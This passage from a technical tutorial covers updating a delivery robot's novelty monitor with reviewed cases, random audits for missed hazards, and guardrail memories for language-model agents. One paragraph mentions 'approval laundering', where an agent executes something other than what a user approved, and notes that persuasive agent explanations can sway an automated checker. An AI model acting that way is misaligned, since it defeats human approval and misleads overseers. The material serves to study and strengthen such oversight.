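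| Embedding version and score | Version 3; score 0.30; threshold 0.20 | Avoiding comparisons between incompatible scores |
| Action | Proposed: cross the mat. Taken: crossed after release | Checking that the judgement covers what the robot did |
| Judge | Day supervisor; viewed live camera for 40 seconds | Weighing the verdict, and finding others by the same judge |
| Outcome | Reached the lift; no fault found within a week | Catching delayed harm |
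| Time | Stopped Monday 08:12; judged 08:13 | Matching the scene to the conditions on that day |
| Reason for review | Alarm | Weighting the case correctly when estimating misses |

The raw input is the most important field to log because it is the only one that engineers can't reconstruct later. Distances between embeddings from different versions of a network are generally meaningless, so a log that holds only embeddings becomes useless when the engineer changes the network.

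For a language-model agent, the raw input must include whatever the action depends on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. The log should therefore keep the script as well as the command.

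The log needs separate entries for the proposed and actual actions because they can differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* mentions research on "approval laundering", in which the agent executes something other than what the user approved. The agent's explanation also needs its own field, so that it can be kept out of the evidence shown to a model acting as judge. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checker because a persuasive one could sway the verdict. In tests, the checker did worse when it could see both the explanations and the results of the agent's commands.

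### Finding the misses that raise no alarm

Even a complete log of alarms is biased. With the dry mat in the reference set, the puddle scores only 0.12, so the monitor raises no alarm, nobody reviews the scene, and the miss never enters the log. All the errors reviewers find are false alarms, so the monitor seems too cautious. An engineer who relies on the log may raise the threshold and cause more misses.

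Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, correct this bias with random audits. The "false positives" in their title are misses. Their reviewers judge whether an input is unfamiliar, but for a delivery robot the reviewer should judge whether the scene is hazardous. With that change, the method works as follows:

1. Send every scene that raises an alarm to a reviewer.
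2. Send each remaining scene to a reviewer with a small probability $p$, whatever its score.
3. Give a hazard a weight of 1 if it raised an alarm and $1/p$ if the random audit found it.
4. Use these weights to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold.
5. Add a margin for chance, and choose the highest threshold at which the total stays within the target.

The weights compensate for the hazards that nobody reviewed. If $p$ is 0.05, a hazard that raises no alarm has a one-in-20 chance of review, so each one that the audit finds stands for 20. For a threshold $\tau$, the estimated miss rate is

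$$\widehat{M}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\le\tau]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The sums run over the hazards that reviewers have found, where $s_i$ is a hazard's novelty score and $w_i$ is its weight. The numerator counts hazards that would raise no alarm at $\tau$, and the denominator estimates the total number of hazards. For instance, a hazard that scored 0.25 raised an alarm at the old threshold of 0.20 but would count as a miss at 0.30. This weighted total comes from *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), which extends the method.

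Suppose the robot logs 40,000 scenes in a month, and 400 of them raise alarms. Reviewers find 180 hazards among the alarms. They also check a random 5% of the other 39,600 scenes, or 1,980, and find one hazard, the puddle. Because they checked only one in 20 of these scenes, the puddle counts as 20 misses. The estimated total is therefore 200 hazards, and the estimated miss rate is 20/200, or 10%. If the robot had logged only alarms, reviewers would have found 180 hazards and no misses.

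One discovery is thin evidence, though. If 20 hazards really did pass without an alarm, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a 5% audit finds none of them. The margin, which statisticians call an upper confidence bound, allows for this. In the experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used

$$\psi=0.5\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left[\ln\ln(0.75\,cN)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]},\qquad c=1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}$$

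Here $N$ is the number of hazards that reviewers have found, $\beta$ is the share of them that came from the random audit, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The double logarithm lets the engineer check the estimate continually without the risk of a misleading result growing with every check. The researchers set $\delta$ at 0.2. They chose the constants by simulation because those in their proof were too cautious for practical use.

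For the robot, $N$ is 181 and $\beta$ is 1/181. With $p$ at 0.05, $c$ is about 3.2 and $\psi$ is about 0.12. The upper estimate of the miss rate at the current threshold is therefore 10% plus 12%, or 22%. Lowering the threshold to 0.11 would catch the puddle and reduce the estimated miss rate to zero, but the 12% margin would remain. If the target is 5%, no threshold qualifies yet, so the method sends every scene to a reviewer until it has found more hazards.

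A larger audit narrows the margin. If reviewers checked 20% of the scenes without alarms and found four hazards, each would represent five hazards among all the scenes without alarms. The estimate would again be 10%, but the margin would fall to about 8%. This would take 7,920 reviews instead of 1,980, and reviewers might tire and miss a larger share of the hazards in the scenes they check.

The method begins with a phase, which can be long, in which a reviewer checks every input. In simulations with a 5% target, reaching the first usable threshold took 1,770 inputs when one in five was unfamiliar and 14,167 when one in 40 was. Both figures correspond to about 354 unfamiliar inputs. If the same number were enough for a robot that meets a hazard once in 1,000 scenes, people would have to review about 354,000 scenes first. For such a robot, the audit is more practical for catching misses than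 for setting the threshold automatically.

The results are better where unfamiliar inputs are common. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that thresholds chosen to accept 95% of familiar images let through 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones on a standard benchmark. Their method let through less than 5% of unfamiliar images in tests where the source of those images stayed the same, while a version without the margin exceeded that limit. The mathematical guarantee assumes that inputs are independent and that the source of unfamiliar ones doesn't change, so it doesn't directly cover consecutive frames from a robot's camera.

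The audit also improves the evidence about safe scenes. Alarms over-represent unusual scenes, but the audited scenes are a random sample of everything the monitor accepted. With the right weights, the two groups together represent all the scenes the robot encountered while working that month.

### When the scoring method changes too

Yamada and colleagues keep the random audit but also retrain the function that computes the novelty score. Their method, ASAT, trains a small neural network on familiar examples and on the unfamiliar ones that reviewers have found. It retrains the network after every 100 new unfamiliar examples at first, and less often later. Because this uses gradient training, it lacks the main convenience of editing a reference set.

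In tests on standard image collections, ASAT kept misses below 5% as long as the source of unfamiliar images didn't change. At first it accepted fewer familiar images than the threshold-only method, because its margin is wider, but it later overtook it. With one common starting score, the share of familiar images accepted had improved by more than 40% by the end. When the unfamiliar images suddenly changed to a new kind, ASAT initially missed more than the threshold-only method, because it had specialised in the old kind.

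The proof of ASAT's safety limit applies to a stricter version than the one in these tests. The stricter version estimates misses only from examples collected after the latest retraining, so no example both shapes the score and tests it. The same precaution makes sense for a reference set. Storing a scene as safe changes the scores too, so that scene can't also serve as a fair test of the updated monitor.

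ASAT also assumes that reviewers are always right, and Yamada and colleagues leave mistaken labels to future work. If reviewers overlook the same share of hazards whether or not an alarm has sounded, the estimated miss rate stays about right, because the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion. But reviewers probably look harder after an alarm. Suppose they recognise all 180 hazards that raised alarms but only 40% of those in the random audit, close to the rate at which the programmers dealt with hidden defects. The 20 misses would then appear as 8 on average, and the estimated miss rate would be 8/188, or about 4%, instead of the true 10%. Mixing audited scenes with alarms, without telling reviewers which are which, should reduce this error.

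### Keeping the evidence with each stored case

MemGuard shows how a system can keep using the evidence about a case after storing it. It manages the lessons that a language-model agent saves while working through a long series of tasks, such as repairing software or using websites. After each task, a language-model verifier scores the run from 1 to 5 on whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. MemGuard rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them. A lesson becomes active only if the average is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60.

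A web agent edited the first row of a table without ever checking that it was the right row, and the website confirmed the edit. The verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average about 0.44 when rescaled to between 0 and 1. MemGuard therefore stored the run as a warning to check a row's identity before editing it.

Each record keeps its average score, confidence, label and time of verification, which MemGuard reuses when it retrieves lessons, resolves contradictions between them and retires old ones. Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a simpler filter that uses the verifier only to decide what to store. On a set of web tasks with the Qwen-3.5-Plus model, the agent succeeded 44.2% of the time without memory, 52.0% with the simple filter and 58.4% with MemGuard. MemGuard did better than the filter in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of that gain comes from merging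 duplicates and removing stale lessons, so it doesn't measure the value of the stored evidence alone.

When the researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with official results for about 52,000 runs, they found that it had accepted 9.3% of the failed runs as successes. They also checked 800 verdicts by hand and found 60 wrong acceptances. MemGuard kept 38 of these out of active memory. Of the other 22, the agent later retrieved 18, and 12 influenced what it did. Six were associated with a later task failure. These figures concern task success, and an agent can complete a task while doing something dangerous.

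A robot's monitor could store similar evidence beside each embedding. MemGuard kept most of its benefit when it based decisions only on the label and the confidence, so a short record may be enough. But MemGuard calculates confidence partly from how well the verifier's judgements agree with one another. A human reviewer's own confidence rating would be a poor substitute, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they dealt with it. The time spent on a review, or a second reviewer's independent verdict, would probably be a better guide to whether to trust the entry.

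## Adding reviewed cases to the reference set

An engineer can turn the supervisor's verdict on the striped mat into a change in the monitor's behaviour in seven steps:

1. The monitor raises an alarm, and the log saves the raw input.
2. A reviewer declares the situation safe, unsafe or unclear. Only a safe verdict leads to the next step.
3. The engineer computes an embedding from the saved input, using the same network version that produced the rest of the reference set.
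4. The engineer measures the distance from the new embedding to its closest stored neighbour, and skips the case if that distance is too small to matter.
5. Otherwise, the engineer adds the embedding to the set, along with the record of who judged the case and how.
6. If the set is now too large, the engineer removes an entry.
7. The engineer keeps the old threshold or computes a new one.

A script can do everything except the review, but the later steps still need care because a poor choice in them can change how the monitor treats scenes unrelated to the mat.

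### How far one approval spreads

The five-point set from the compression example, which contains (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), has a threshold of 1. A scene at (4,1) is 2 away from its closest neighbour, so it raises an alarm. Suppose a reviewer approves that scene and the engineer adds it to the set.

| Scene | Score before | Score after | If the threshold stays at 1 | If the threshold rises to 2 |
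|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1), approved | 2.00 | 0 | Accepted | Accepted |
| (4.5,1.5), harmless | 2.55 | 0.71 | Accepted | Accepted |
| (4,1.8), a hazard | 2.15 | 0.80 | Accepted | Accepted |
| (0,−1.5), never reviewed | 1.50 | 1.50 | Alarm | Accepted |

Adding the entry stops the monitor from flagging (4.5,1.5), as the engineer intended, but also stops it from flagging the hazard at (4,1.8), which could be the puddle on the mat. A new entry can lower a scene's score but never raise it, so with a fixed threshold, each addition can remove false alarms but risks new misses. Removing an entry can make the monitor catch hazards it had missed, but risks more false alarms.

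If the engineer recomputes the threshold as the largest leave-one-out distance, it rises to 2, because (4,1) is 2 away from its closest neighbour. The monitor then accepts any scene within 2 of a stored example, twice the previous distance. It now accepts the scene at (0,−1.5), which is far from the approved case, even though nobody has reviewed a similar scene.

A percentile threshold gives some protection. With α at 80%, it would stay at 1 because five of the six distances are still 1. In a set of 1,000 examples, one isolated addition would hardly move the 95th percentile, but 60 could determine it. Approved alarms tend to be isolated because each was farther than the threshold from every stored example when it stopped the robot.

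It is safer to recompute the threshold from a separate sample of ordinary scenes that never enter the reference set. Adding cases to the set can only lower those scenes' scores, so any given percentile of the scores will fall or stay the same.

Neither method catches the hazard at (4,1.8). A threshold of 0.75 would catch it and still accept (4.5,1.5), but the robot would then stop for any ordinary scene elsewhere that is 0.8 or 0.9 from its closest match. The engineer can accept those stops, leave (4,1) out of the set and keep stopping there, or add it and risk missing the hazard. To avoid all three, the monitor needs an embedding that separates the two scenes better, or a smaller threshold for (4,1) than for the other entries.

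### Testing the loop on factory photographs

Abbas and colleagues tested such an update loop on PatchCore, using the same benchmark of 15 product types as PatchCore's inventors. Their simpler version of the detector uses 784 patches per photograph and scores each patch by its average distance to the nine closest stored patches, instead of only the closest. It averaged an AUROC of 0.934 before any corrections.

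In each round, a simulated reviewer labelled one misclassified photograph as normal or defective, and the program edited the reference set at once. After a false alarm, the basic version stored all 784 patches. A second version added a novelty gate, which stores only patches that differ enough from what the set already contains:

$$M\leftarrow M\cup\{p\in P(x):\ \min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert_2>g\}$$

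Here $P(x)$ is the set of patches in the photograph and $M$ is the reference set. The researchers fixed the limit $g$ before the first correction. They set it to the median distance between a patch in the normal photographs available for review and its closest stored patch.

For each product, they divided the test photographs in 20 different ways, each time keeping 30% out of the corrections and measuring AUROC only on those. Starting from fully built sets, the average changes included these:

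| Product | AUROC before | Change, all patches stored | Change, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146 | +0.101 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098 | +0.089 |
| Zipper | 0.877 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Screw | 0.870 | +0.040 | +0.048 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047 | −0.031 |

Without the gate, the corrections significantly worsened results for tiles and the three products at the bottom of the table. With the gate, they significantly worsened results only for the metal grid. The gate admitted few new patches to sets that already covered normal appearance well, an average of 65 per correction for tiles compared with 271 for metal nuts. It admitted 230 for the grid, and results still got worse, so the grid's errors apparently don't come from gaps in the set.

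Abbas and colleagues attribute the harm to redundant patches that changed decisions the detector had been getting right. Averaging over nine neighbours probably contributes. If a defect resembles one stored patch, its other eight neighbours may be far away and keep its score high. Adding several near-copies of that patch would lower the average and hide the defect. A monitor that uses only the closest match is less affected by near-copies, because adding an example at distance $r$ from an existing one can't lower any score by more than $r$.

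If a monitor stores one embedding per scene, a median gate will rarely block the first approval of something new. The scene raised an alarm, so its distance from the set exceeds the threshold, which is normally well above the median distance. The gate is more useful for a backlog. If the mat stopped the robot on three mornings before anyone reviewed the alarms, the engineer should add Monday's case, then compare Tuesday's and Wednesday's with the updated set. Both will probably be too close to Monday's to be worth storing. *Membrane* (2026) describes a similar rule for a memory used to screen requests to language models. Its planner creates an entry only if no retrieved entry covers the pattern, and otherwise refines an entry, deletes a misleading one or skips the case.

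### Starting from ten photographs

Corrections helped most when the reference set was small. Abbas and colleagues built new sets from ten normal photographs per product, which left 78 patches after compression, and allowed up to 90 gated corrections. Results improved significantly for 12 of the 15 products and got significantly worse for none. For the 11 products where the small set initially performed clearly worse than the full one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap.

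The score for metal nuts rose from 0.677 to 0.927 after an average of 42 reviews, passing the 0.900 scored with the full, uncorrected reference set. The score for capsules rose from 0.560 to only 0.699 after 80 reviews, compared with 0.940 for their full set. A monitor on a new factory line could therefore start with very few examples, but for some products it would remain unreliable even after many corrections.

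The comparison with the full sets may overstate the benefit of the corrections, because compression had kept about eight patches from each original photograph, while a correction could add hundreds. Some of the gain may come from storing more patches per photograph, and a full set with less compression might also have done better.

The simulated reviewer was always right, because the program took its answers from the benchmark's labels. A real reviewer who mistook a defective product for a normal one could add up to 784 of its patches to the reference set. That would be a small part of a set with 12,000 patches, but ten times the size of the 78-patch set. A second reviewer therefore seems sensible for a new monitor until its set has grown.

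The order of review made no significant difference to the final result. Choosing the photographs closest to the threshold worked about as well as choosing at random, probably because the reviewer saw nearly all the errors either way. The order might matter more in a building with more alarms than its supervisors can review.

### Why deleting entries didn't help

The loop was also meant to correct missed defects. It found the patch in the defective photograph that was farthest from the reference set and deleted the five stored patches closest to it, so that similar defects would score higher.

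On toothbrushes, deletions alone lowered the average AUROC slightly, from 0.826 to 0.814. Additions alone gave the same final result as additions and deletions together in all 20 splits. In an earlier test on a single split, the researchers aimed the deletions at the patch that had determined the photograph's score, and AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.55 regardless of how many patches they removed each time.

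The detector misses a defect that looks like a stored normal example. Deleting that example can help it catch the defect, but can also cause false alarms on good products. In the five-point example, deleting (4,1) would restore both the alarm for the hazard at (4,1.8) and the false alarm at (4.5,1.5). Deletion makes more sense when the case was stored by mistake.

Abbas and colleagues also tried adding an unfamiliar-example bank, a second stored set of patches from confirmed defects. They scored each photograph by comparing its distances to the two sets. AUROC fell by 0.23 for pills and 0.30 for screws, and for cables it was about the same as with the ordinary loop. The bank made large areas of normal appearance look defective. This could easily happen when reviewers label whole photographs, because most of a scratched pill looks like any other pill.

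### What the corrections say about retraining

Each correction adds a labelled normal photograph, so the gains might come only from having more data. To test this, the researchers compared three ways of labelling toothbrush photographs. The correction loop scored 0.972 with an average of 12.6 labels. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen photographs gave 0.901. Labelling all of the about 29 photographs in the review pool and storing every normal one gave 0.974.

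The corrections therefore worked about as well as having the same normal photographs from the start. PatchCore's feature network stays fixed, and "training" the detector only means building its reference set, so this result doesn't show that editing a set beats retraining a network. The loop's practical advantage is that it can use labels that become available after the detector is in service.

Abbas and colleagues put the labelling effort at 43% of a full review, but that figure depends on a simulation that showed the reviewer only the detector's mistakes, on average 7.6 false alarms and 5.0 missed defects. A real inspector doesn't know which alarms are false and wouldn't see the missed defects. The pool contained about 21 defective toothbrushes, so an inspector would have had to check roughly 16 correct alarms to find the false ones, or about 24 labels in total. If someone already inspects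 every alarm, though, those labels require no extra work.

### Limiting the size of the set

The toothbrush set grew about 14-fold during the corrections. To limit search time, Abbas and colleagues capped every set at 12,000 patches and discarded patches at random when an addition pushed a set over the cap. Removing the cap doubled the scoring time and significantly changed the result for only one product, transistors, which gained 0.021.

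Random removal may work less well for a robot that learns for years. If a full set of 12,000 patches receives 784 new ones and then shrinks back to 12,000, each patch has about a 94% chance of staying. After ten such additions, the chance falls to 53%. Factory photographs contain many similar patches that can replace a lost one, but the delivery robot has only two recordings of a fire drill. If it loses them, it may stop again in a situation that someone approved long ago.

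Removing the entries that the monitor matches least often would discard the fire drill even sooner. Removing one of the two entries that are closest together is better, because it raises any closest-match score by at most the distance between them. The log keeps the raw input and the review record, so the removed entry can be added back later without another review.

Storing a summary instead of examples also saves space. *incDFM* (Rios, Ahuja and colleagues) keeps one small statistical model for each class or task, but builds it from inputs that the detector selected as new, without human review.

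### Learning new classes with a human authority

An earlier system for image classifiers combined additions to a monitor with retraining of the network. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, started from the box monitor described earlier and replaced its yes-or-no answer with a distance:

$$d(p,B)=\max_i\frac{|c_i-p_i|}{r_i}$$

Here $p$ is the new input's embedding, $c$ is the centre of a cluster of known examples, and $r_i$ is half the width of the cluster's box in direction $i$. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. Each class has its own threshold $t$, which starts at 1, roughly the edge of the box.

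When the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor asks a human authority for the correct class. If the network was right, the alarm was false. The monitor doesn't respond to every false alarm, but when fewer than 90% of its alarms have been correct, it moves the cluster centres towards the new data and raises the threshold:

$$t_{\text{new}}=t+(d-t)\cdot\frac{s^*}{s}$$

The fraction compares $s^*$, the number of examples needed to learn a new class, with $s$, the number already collected for this one. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, explains that the fraction reduces the influence of outliers. The formula can raise the threshold but not lower it.

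The five-point set shows how widely such a change acts. Treated as a single cluster, the set has centre (0.8, 0.6) and half-widths of 1 and 0.5. The approved scene at (4, 1) and the hazard at (4, 1.8) are both at distance 3.2, so no threshold can separate them. If $s$ is twice $s^*$, one correction raises the threshold from 1 to 2.1, and the approved scene still sets off the alarm. At a threshold of 3.2, the monitor accepts the approved scene, but it also accepts the hazard and a scene at (−2.4, 0.6), on the opposite side of the data.

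If the authority's answer shows that the network was wrong, the system saves the image for retraining. It retrains a copy of the network when it has collected enough examples of a new class, normally 5% of the average class size, or when accuracy falls below 95% of its original level. The copy gets a new output layer that includes the new class. It helps the monitor but does not replace the original network.

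Lukina and colleagues tested the system on five image collections, with about half the classes unknown at the start and a limit on the number of questions. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The distance monitor had the highest precision on four of the five collections. On handwritten digits, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the original boxes and 0.71 for a monitor based on the network's own confidence. The number of questions also fell as the distance monitor learned.

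On traffic signs, the confidence monitor did best with 0.75, and the distance monitor reached 0.67. Kueffner and colleagues explain that once the monitor has learned most kinds of sign, a new kind may be very close to a known one. A reference set that keeps growing could have the same problem.

Adjusting the monitor took 19 to 82 seconds on a laptop, depending on the collection, and rebuilding it for a retrained network took up to 41 minutes. The retrained copies were sometimes much less accurate than a network trained on every class from the start. On one set of colour photographs, the retrained copy was right 54% of the time, compared with 79% for the network trained on every class.

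Precision doesn't measure misses, and the authority sees only inputs that raised an alarm. An engineer using this method would therefore need the random audits described earlier to notice that the threshold had risen too high.

### Retraining the monitor on its false alarms

In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella retrained the monitor of a simulated self-driving car. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal camera images. It reproduces unfamiliar images less accurately, so its error serves as the novelty score.

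The researchers classified the alarms without human review, treating an alarm as false if the car appeared to be driving well. They tried two ways of judging this. One checked whether the car stayed within 1.5 metres of its ideal path. The other ran the steering network several times with different neurons switched off and checked whether its outputs agreed. They then added copies of the false-alarm images to the training data and retrained the autoencoder.

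In familiar conditions, the false-alarm rate fell from 5.12% to 0.09%. In light rain, which was new to the monitor, it fell from 13.48% to 1.05%. The threshold stayed the same. The monitor detected both driving failures that occurred in the rain, before and after retraining, but two failures are too few to show that misses didn't increase.

These reductions are large, but the tests used the same simulated track that supplied the new training images. The reductions also can't be compared directly with the factory results, which are AUROC scores on different photographs. Retraining may suit a broad change such as rain, which affects every image on the route. Retraining for one striped mat would be excessive, because it can change the monitor's scores anywhere in the building.

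Stocco and Tonella acknowledge another risk in how they choose images. A car may drive normally through a situation that should have raised an alarm, and retraining then makes the monitor less sensitive to similar situations. The agreement check was also slow, so they limited the car to 15 miles per hour, half the speed at which they had collected the original data. An engineer could avoid both problems by retraining only on alarms that a person has reviewed, but the monitor would learn more slowly.

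### Storing safety checks instead of familiar situations

Actions that look similar can differ in safety when a language-model agent takes them. Two commands to move a file may look almost identical even though one would overwrite an existing file at the destination. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores safety checks for each kind of action. When the agent is about to move a file, the system looks up similar past actions and retrieves checks such as whether the destination is free.

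Two copies of a language model maintain this memory. One revises the retrieved checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. The other carries out each check, using a tool if necessary, and deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate actions. If a check fails, the system blocks the agent's action.

A monitor with a reference set lets the agent continue when the current situation is similar enough to an approved case. AGrail uses similarity only to choose which checks to run, and the situation still has to pass them. A delivery robot with this kind of memory would respond to the striped mat by checking whether it was wet. If it could reliably detect water, it could catch the puddle that a monitor would miss by matching the mat to a stored image of it dry.

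In a test of rules for web agents, AGrail with the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9% without memory, 70.9% with a memory built beforehand and then frozen, and 84.1% when it kept updating the memory during the test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, the scores were 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.1%. These models are old, and the stronger one had little room to improve. The small model's accuracy also depended on the order of the cases, averaging 72.8% across three shuffled orders with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

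No person approves changes to AGrail's memory, so a mistaken deletion can remove a useful check. Running the checks also requires language-model calls before each action, which would be too slow for a robot that has to react several times a second.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) compares AGrail with systems that learn from reported mistakes. One retrieves similar corrected cases, much like a reference set that also contains unsafe examples. Another turns each mistake into a broad written rule. The paper's own system, also called LiSA, combines broad rules with narrower ones. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here give equal weight to allowed and refused cases. For the last column, the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels to imitate user errors.

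| Method | Correct labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Stored cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Broad rules did better than stored cases when the labels were correct, because one correction could help in many situations. Their performance also fell more when labels were wrong, because one bad report could affect just as many situations. Storing individual cases limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but the monitor also learns less from each correct one.

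LiSA waits for evidence before it uses a broad rule. It counts how often later reports support or contradict the rule, then uses these counts to calculate a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability. With a 10% lower bound, for instance, a rule with one supporting report and no contradictions would score about 0.32, and one with ten supporting reports and no contradictions about 0.81. A simple success rate would give both rules a perfect score.

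When similar cases have received different verdicts, LiSA writes narrow rules for each side and shows them to the language model making the decision. In one group of reports, sharing that a friend had attended a public lecture was acceptable for an ordinary talk but not for a fringe event. With correct labels, removing these narrow rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931. A robot's monitor could treat (4,1) and (4,1.8) similarly by storing both verdicts and sending any scene close to both to a slower check.

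## Deciding how far one approved case vouches for similar ones

Adding a scene to the reference set can also lead the monitor to approve similar scenes. If the monitor uses only the closest match, it approves any scene within the threshold distance of an entry. With a threshold of 0.20, storing the dry mat also approves the puddle, which is 0.12 away. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when an agent can safely reuse an answer from a similar case and when it should ask for a new one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the theory in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

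Both papers concern errors that nobody can repair. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every action to see what works, which fails if one action wrecks the robot. In the 2025 paper's example, an agent faces two untried actions and can't tell which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. The papers therefore add a mentor, who can show the agent what to do in its current state. For the delivery robot, the mentor is the supervisor.

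### The assumption behind a borrowed answer

The theory rests on an assumption called local generalization:

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is another state, and $\pi^m$ gives the mentor's action in each. The function $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $L$ is a constant. The left side compares the mentor's action for $s$ with the mentor's action for $s'$, both taken in $s$. Using the action from $s'$ can therefore add risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the states.

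Suppose the supervisor would cross the dry mat but stop at the wet one, where crossing wrecks the robot one time in 20. Borrowing "cross" from the dry mat, a distance of 0.12 away, then adds 0.05 to the risk, so $L$ must be at least 0.05/0.12, or about 0.42. With that value, an action borrowed within a radius of 0.20 can raise the risk by as much as 0.083.

The 2024 paper shows that the assumption follows from two simpler ones: the risk of any fixed action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the mentor always chooses the safest action. In $s'$, the mentor's action for $s'$ is therefore at least as safe as its action for $s$. Moving from $s'$ to $s$ changes each action's risk by at most $L$ times the distance, so in $s$ the mentor's action for $s'$ can be riskier than its action for $s$ by at most $2L$ times the distance.

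### Asking when nothing similar is stored

The algorithm in the 2025 paper applies this assumption at every step:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm finds the closest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state lies within a radius ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state together with that action.

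The store starts empty, so the agent asks at the first step. It also asks with probability $k/T$ on each of $T$ steps and uses those answers to improve its policy.

The algorithm must compare a new case only with stored cases of the same action, because the action the agent now proposes can be wrong even in a familiar state. Suppose the robot reaches the glass door that someone has left ajar, and the supervisor tells it to wait. If the store held only states, the door would now be familiar, and the next day the robot could drive into it. Because the store also holds actions, the algorithm searches only the scenes where the supervisor chose to drive on. The closest is 0.28 away, so the robot asks the supervisor again.

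A reference set that contains only approved scenes avoids this mistake but can lead to a similar one. A supervisor's approval to cross the mat does not cover parking on it in front of the lift. The engineer should therefore store the approved action with each embedding and compare it with the action the robot proposes.

### What the theory guarantees

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the mentor. For catastrophes, they add up the extra risk over the whole run. This total is at most the number of mistaken proposals multiplied by $L\varepsilon$, the most extra risk that one mistaken proposal can add.

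If the agent asks at random about $k$ times, its policy makes roughly $T/k$ mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For states with $n$ dimensions, the paper sets $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which gives

$$\frac{T}{k}\cdot L\varepsilon \;=\; T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\cdot L\,T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} \;=\; L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

The total extra risk therefore approaches zero as the planned run gets longer, despite the added steps. The number of requests grows more slowly than $T$, so the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero.

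The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The mentor must follow one fixed policy, so two supervisors who disagree would violate this condition. That policy must belong to a class the agent knows, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many patterns of answers its policies can produce. The states may change over time, but they must not suddenly concentrate in a tiny region. This restriction on the states is unnecessary if the class meets a stricter limit, a finite Littlestone dimension. The agent must also measure the distance to its closest stored case perfectly.

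The limit on the mentor's policy is necessary. In one proof, Plaut and colleagues divide a line into many short sections and choose the safe action in each by a coin toss. Local generalization holds, but the agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the safe action in the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and over a long run it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

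The 2025 paper also covers agents that have to complete tasks. It compares the agent's whole run with how the mentor would have done from the same starting point. If a delivery robot falls down the stairs on its first day, every later delivery it misses therefore counts against it. If the effects of actions also satisfy local generalization, the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor approaches zero.

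A monitor attached to a fixed robot policy keeps only part of this protection. Each borrowed action still adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, but the policy doesn't learn from the supervisor's answers, so it keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the robot makes 40,000 decisions a month and proposes the wrong action in 40 of them. With $L$ at 0.42 and the radius at 0.20, the theory allows up to 40 × 0.083, or about 3.3, wrecked robots a month. Limiting that to 0.1 a month would require a radius of 0.006.

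A fixed robot would also keep making the same request. If it proposes to drive through the open door every morning, the supervisor has to say "wait" every morning, because the store never gains a nearby case of driving through. The engineer could prevent this by letting the monitor reuse nearby refusals as well as approvals, although the published algorithm doesn't.

### Counting the requests

To show that the agent eventually asks less often, Plaut and colleagues divide its requests into three groups. About $k$ are random. Others come when the agent proposed the wrong action, so the limit on mistakes also limits the number of these requests. The rest come when the agent proposed the right action but had no similar case to support it.

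Any two states in this last group for which the mentor chose the same action must be more than ε apart. When the second arrived, the first was already in the store with that action, so the agent would have acted without asking if the two had been within ε of each other. A bounded region has room for only a limited number of states that far apart. The total for all actions is therefore at most the limit for one action times the number of actions.

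Pooling all the requests would invalidate this argument, because the robot that asks at the same door every morning produces many requests from almost the same place. The 2024 paper notes this problem and avoids it by counting the requests for each action separately.

The number of separate states that can fit in a space grows very quickly with its dimension. With a radius of 0.1, 10 states fit on a line of length 1, at least 100 fit in a unit square, and at least ten billion fit in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

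### What happens in hundreds of dimensions
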